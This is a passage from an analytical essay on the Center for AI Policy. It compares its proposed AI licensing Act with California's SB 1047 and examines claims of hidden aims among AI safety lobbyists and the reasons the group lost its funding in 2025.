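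A group that asks for less than it wants isn't necessarily hiding its larger aim, and legislators can usually find that aim if they look. The five proposals show that several groups wanted strict limits on advanced AI, including limits on open models. They differ on whether to license development, pause it or only restrict how developers release their models, and Weiss-Blatt's summary doesn't indicate that any of them used CAIP's text.

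### Was there a plan to ask for more later?

CAIP did have a plan with stages. In its 2023 launch post, *Introducing the Center for AI Policy*, it said its regulation "aims to build that capacity", meaning the government's ability to halt unsafe development. Green-Lowe wrote in 2025 that if the government decided tomorrow to enforce a moratorium, it would not know who owned advanced chips or who was leasing data centres. He said it would need months to hire experts and agree on standards before it could order anyone to stop. CAIP's bill would start that work in advance. CAIP was not advocating a pause, but he presented this as one of the bill's advantages for people who wanted one.

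A critic can fairly call this a first step towards a shutdown. CAIP also stated this policy on a public website from the beginning, but that does not show whether anyone else had the same plan.

Green-Lowe described CAIP as one of "very few organizations that are able and willing to openly advocate" mandatory safety standards. This usually counts in the movement's favour, because it suggests that most groups were not asking for anything like the Act. But his wording is also consistent with some groups wanting binding rules and not saying so. A reader who commented on his appeal for donations complained of a tendency among AI safety lobbyists to "never say what we actually mean" so that they could "get in the right rooms". The former employee also thought CAIP was unusual in describing catastrophic risk as such, "rather than in more immediately palatable language".

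These remarks are the best evidence for concealment, and they come from people on CAIP's side. They suggest that some lobbyists kept quiet about how frightened they were. A group could do that and still want nothing stronger than outside audits, so the remarks do not establish that anyone was hiding a licensing scheme. They also do not fit every group. The former employee's post lists organisations that readers might support instead of CAIP. PauseAI US openly campaigns for a treaty banning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The head of lobbying at the AI Policy Network has discussed superintelligence on Fox News and before a House committee. The lobbying arm of CAIS was concentrating on the security of AI chips. Showing that these were parts of one strategy would take private documents, which critics have not produced.

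The dates don't suggest a sequence either. CAIP had its main proposals in 2023, Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, and CAIP published the Act a few weeks later. Different groups were proposing the milder bill and the harsher one at the same time, to different legislatures.

### The Act and SB 1047

Readers can check Chilson's claim that the two bills would have a "similarly authoritarian effect" against the Californian text. The version of 5 June 2024, in the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024), predates his article by about a month. By then Wiener had amended the bill six times, and legislators made larger changes before passing it at the end of August.

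| | The Act | SB 1047 in June 2024 | SB 1047 as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Duties from 10^24 FLOP, permits for dangerous or frontier models | Models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million in computing | Much the same, but officials could change the compute figure from 2027 |
| Permission | Four permits | None, but developers certify that they comply | None, but developers publish a safety plan and hire an outside auditor |
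| Regulator | A new federal agency | A division of the state's technology department | A nine-member board, with no division |
| Main penalties | Prison, fines and damages | Fines of up to 10% of the model's computing cost, or 30% for repeat violations, and prosecution for perjury | Similar fines, but only after harm or an imminent threat, and no perjury clause |
| Emergencies | The government could halt all frontier AI work | Developers and large computing providers must be able to shut models down | The same duty to be able to shut models down |

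The pairing works best for what developers had to do before training. Under the June text of SB 1047, a developer had to write a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down, and refrain from training if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The developer also had to "implement all covered guidance", including guidance from the new Frontier Model Division. Guidance that a company must implement is close to a regulation, so Chilson had reason to worry about who would staff the division. Both bills also required computing providers to check their customers, protected whistleblowers, and directed courts to interpret them liberally, though SB 1047 gave that direction in one sentence and CAIP's bill in a paragraph.

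Chilson's claim of a similar effect is also fairly strong for open models. Reason's *California's AI Bill Threatens To Derail Open-Source Innovation* argued in August 2024 that developers would stop publishing models if they had to answer for what strangers did with altered copies. CAIP's bill raised the same worry because it did not allow openness as a defence. But Wiener had already softened SB 1047 on this point by June. Developers had to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled, and a model that someone else had retrained with more than a quarter of the original computing power no longer counted as a derivative.

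The comparison is wrong about veto power, because the June text had no procedure for approving or blocking research proposals. The division would have reviewed certificates, issued guidance and advised the state's Attorney General, who would have had to persuade a court to act. Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 1047 is a troubling development for AI governance* made a similar mistake when it said regulators could order a company to delete its model. Only a court could order that, and only after harm or an imminent risk to the public.

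Chilson's complaint about proving a negative fits the earlier drafts better, because they required developers to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. The June amendments changed this to "reasonable assurance", defined as less than full or practical certainty. By August the standard was reasonable care, the familiar test from negligence law.

He was also wrong that SB 1047 would give the governor additional emergency powers. Under the June text, the division would advise the governor on which AI incidents might justify a state of emergency and appoint a committee to help, but this guidance would not modify the governor's authority "in any way". The bill contained nothing like a nationwide halt or guards removing people from a data centre.

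Chilson's complaint about the Act's funding did not apply in California. The state division could charge fees only to cover its reasonable costs, and could spend the money only when the legislature voted to release it. The criminal penalties were also narrower. Reason Foundation warned that a developer convicted of perjury could face up to four years in prison, which is a serious threat to an executive who signs a certificate. But that penalty was for lying under oath, whereas CAIP's Act would have imprisoned people for training a model after a refusal. Legislators removed the perjury clause before the final vote.

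Both bills rested on the premise that developers of the most powerful models should take precautions before anyone gets hurt, and they used some of the same tools. They differed on who should decide whether a model could go ahead. SB 1047 left that decision to the developer, who could be sued for deciding badly, while the Act gave it to a panel. A reader who relied on the Act to understand SB 1047 would have wrongly expected permits, emergency seizures and a self-financing regulator.

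Later state bills moved further from the Act. CSIS described an emerging consensus on having developers adopt and publish safety frameworks. The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that works in state legislatures, co-sponsored California's next AI safety bill, SB 53, and worked closely with the legislators who wrote New York's. Both bills were milder than SB 1047. The veto of SB 1047 probably explains much of this, so the milder bills are weak evidence of what their sponsors would have preferred. But if there was a plan to start with mild bills and work up to the Act, the bills were getting milder by 2025.

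### Why CAIP lost its funding

CAIP needed about $1.6 million a year for a staff of ten. The former employee very roughly estimated that all spending on AI safety came to $800 million a year, of which perhaps $20 million went to this kind of advocacy. On those figures, CAIP's budget was about 0.2% of the total. Most of the movement's money paid for research.

Green-Lowe said that in 2024 several donors promised six-figure sums after half-hour video calls, and that hiring was harder than raising money. The money stopped in 2025. CAIP applied unsuccessfully to Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures and the Long-Term Future Fund, among others. MIRI and Scott Alexander, who both appear in the critics' accounts of the movement's extremism or secrecy, also turned it down.

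The record doesn't support the conclusion that the funders were punishing CAIP for the Act. In its rejection letter, Open Philanthropy praised CAIP's "capacity for developing and refining detailed policy ideas" but doubted its "political aptitudes" and its record as a lobbyist. Open Philanthropy also said it had little money for groups of CAIP's legal type, which may lobby freely but cannot offer donors a tax deduction. Longview said that CAIP was doing good work, but that Longview had more promising opportunities than its donors could fund. Green-Lowe later wrote that no funder had ever told him his policy proposals were unrealistic.

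The Long-Term Future Fund sent CAIP a standard rejection in March 2024, before the public launch and the hostile articles. When Green-Lowe asked again a year later, one of the fund's managers worried that CAIP was blurring the line between the danger of extinction and ordinary problems such as unreliable software, and might sacrifice honesty to gain influence. This concern is nearly the opposite of finding the Act too extreme. It is also some evidence against Chilson's portrayal of a movement that prefers to disguise its fears, since this grantmaker wanted CAIP to state them more plainly.

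However, rejection letters are polite and may leave out reasons, and the phrase "political aptitudes" is broad. A funder might well have held it against CAIP that it published a sweeping bill that had no sponsor and was easy for Reason to attack. The former employee found that funders worried about advocates who might make AI safety a partisan issue or lock in bad rules, and the Act could have raised both concerns. It may have contributed to the refusals, but nobody involved has said so on the record.

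People close to CAIP gave other reasons. The former employee had heard from several people that CAIP hired too quickly, put some staff in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. Its staff disagreed about strategy, and two of the founding team left early. Green-Lowe put more weight on the departure of Thomas Larsen, the first chief executive. He said Larsen had lost interest "mostly for private reasons", and thought funders read far too much into it. He also blamed grantmakers for judging advocacy without written criteria, and for knowing much more about research than about politics. Green-Lowe had an obvious interest in explanations that did not reflect badly on his own management, although the former employee agreed with some of them.

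Another possible reason is that press coverage linking AI safety groups to their donors had made it riskier for well-known donors to support lobbying. A reader with experience in government relations suggested this but did not know whether it had affected CAIP. If it did, the critics' articles about a billionaire-funded movement helped to distance those donors from CAIP, which had written the movement's most ambitious bill.

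The refusals are strong evidence that the funders did not control CAIP or use it to carry out a common plan. They are weaker evidence that the funders did not share its aims, because a donor can want strict AI laws and still think a particular group is bad at getting them passed.

Green-Lowe's public appeal in May 2025 raised some money, including $10,000 from one reader, but not enough. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported the closure the following month. The corporation and its website survived without paid staff, and Green-Lowe said he would return full time if someone provided the money. The former employee compiled internal documents for anyone who wanted to start a "CAIP 2.0", and said several people were excited by the idea. But in September 2025 the same post reported no other advocacy group developing legislation of comparable strength. Other organisations have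 since published their own licensing and liability proposals, but none is known to have taken over CAIP's draft.
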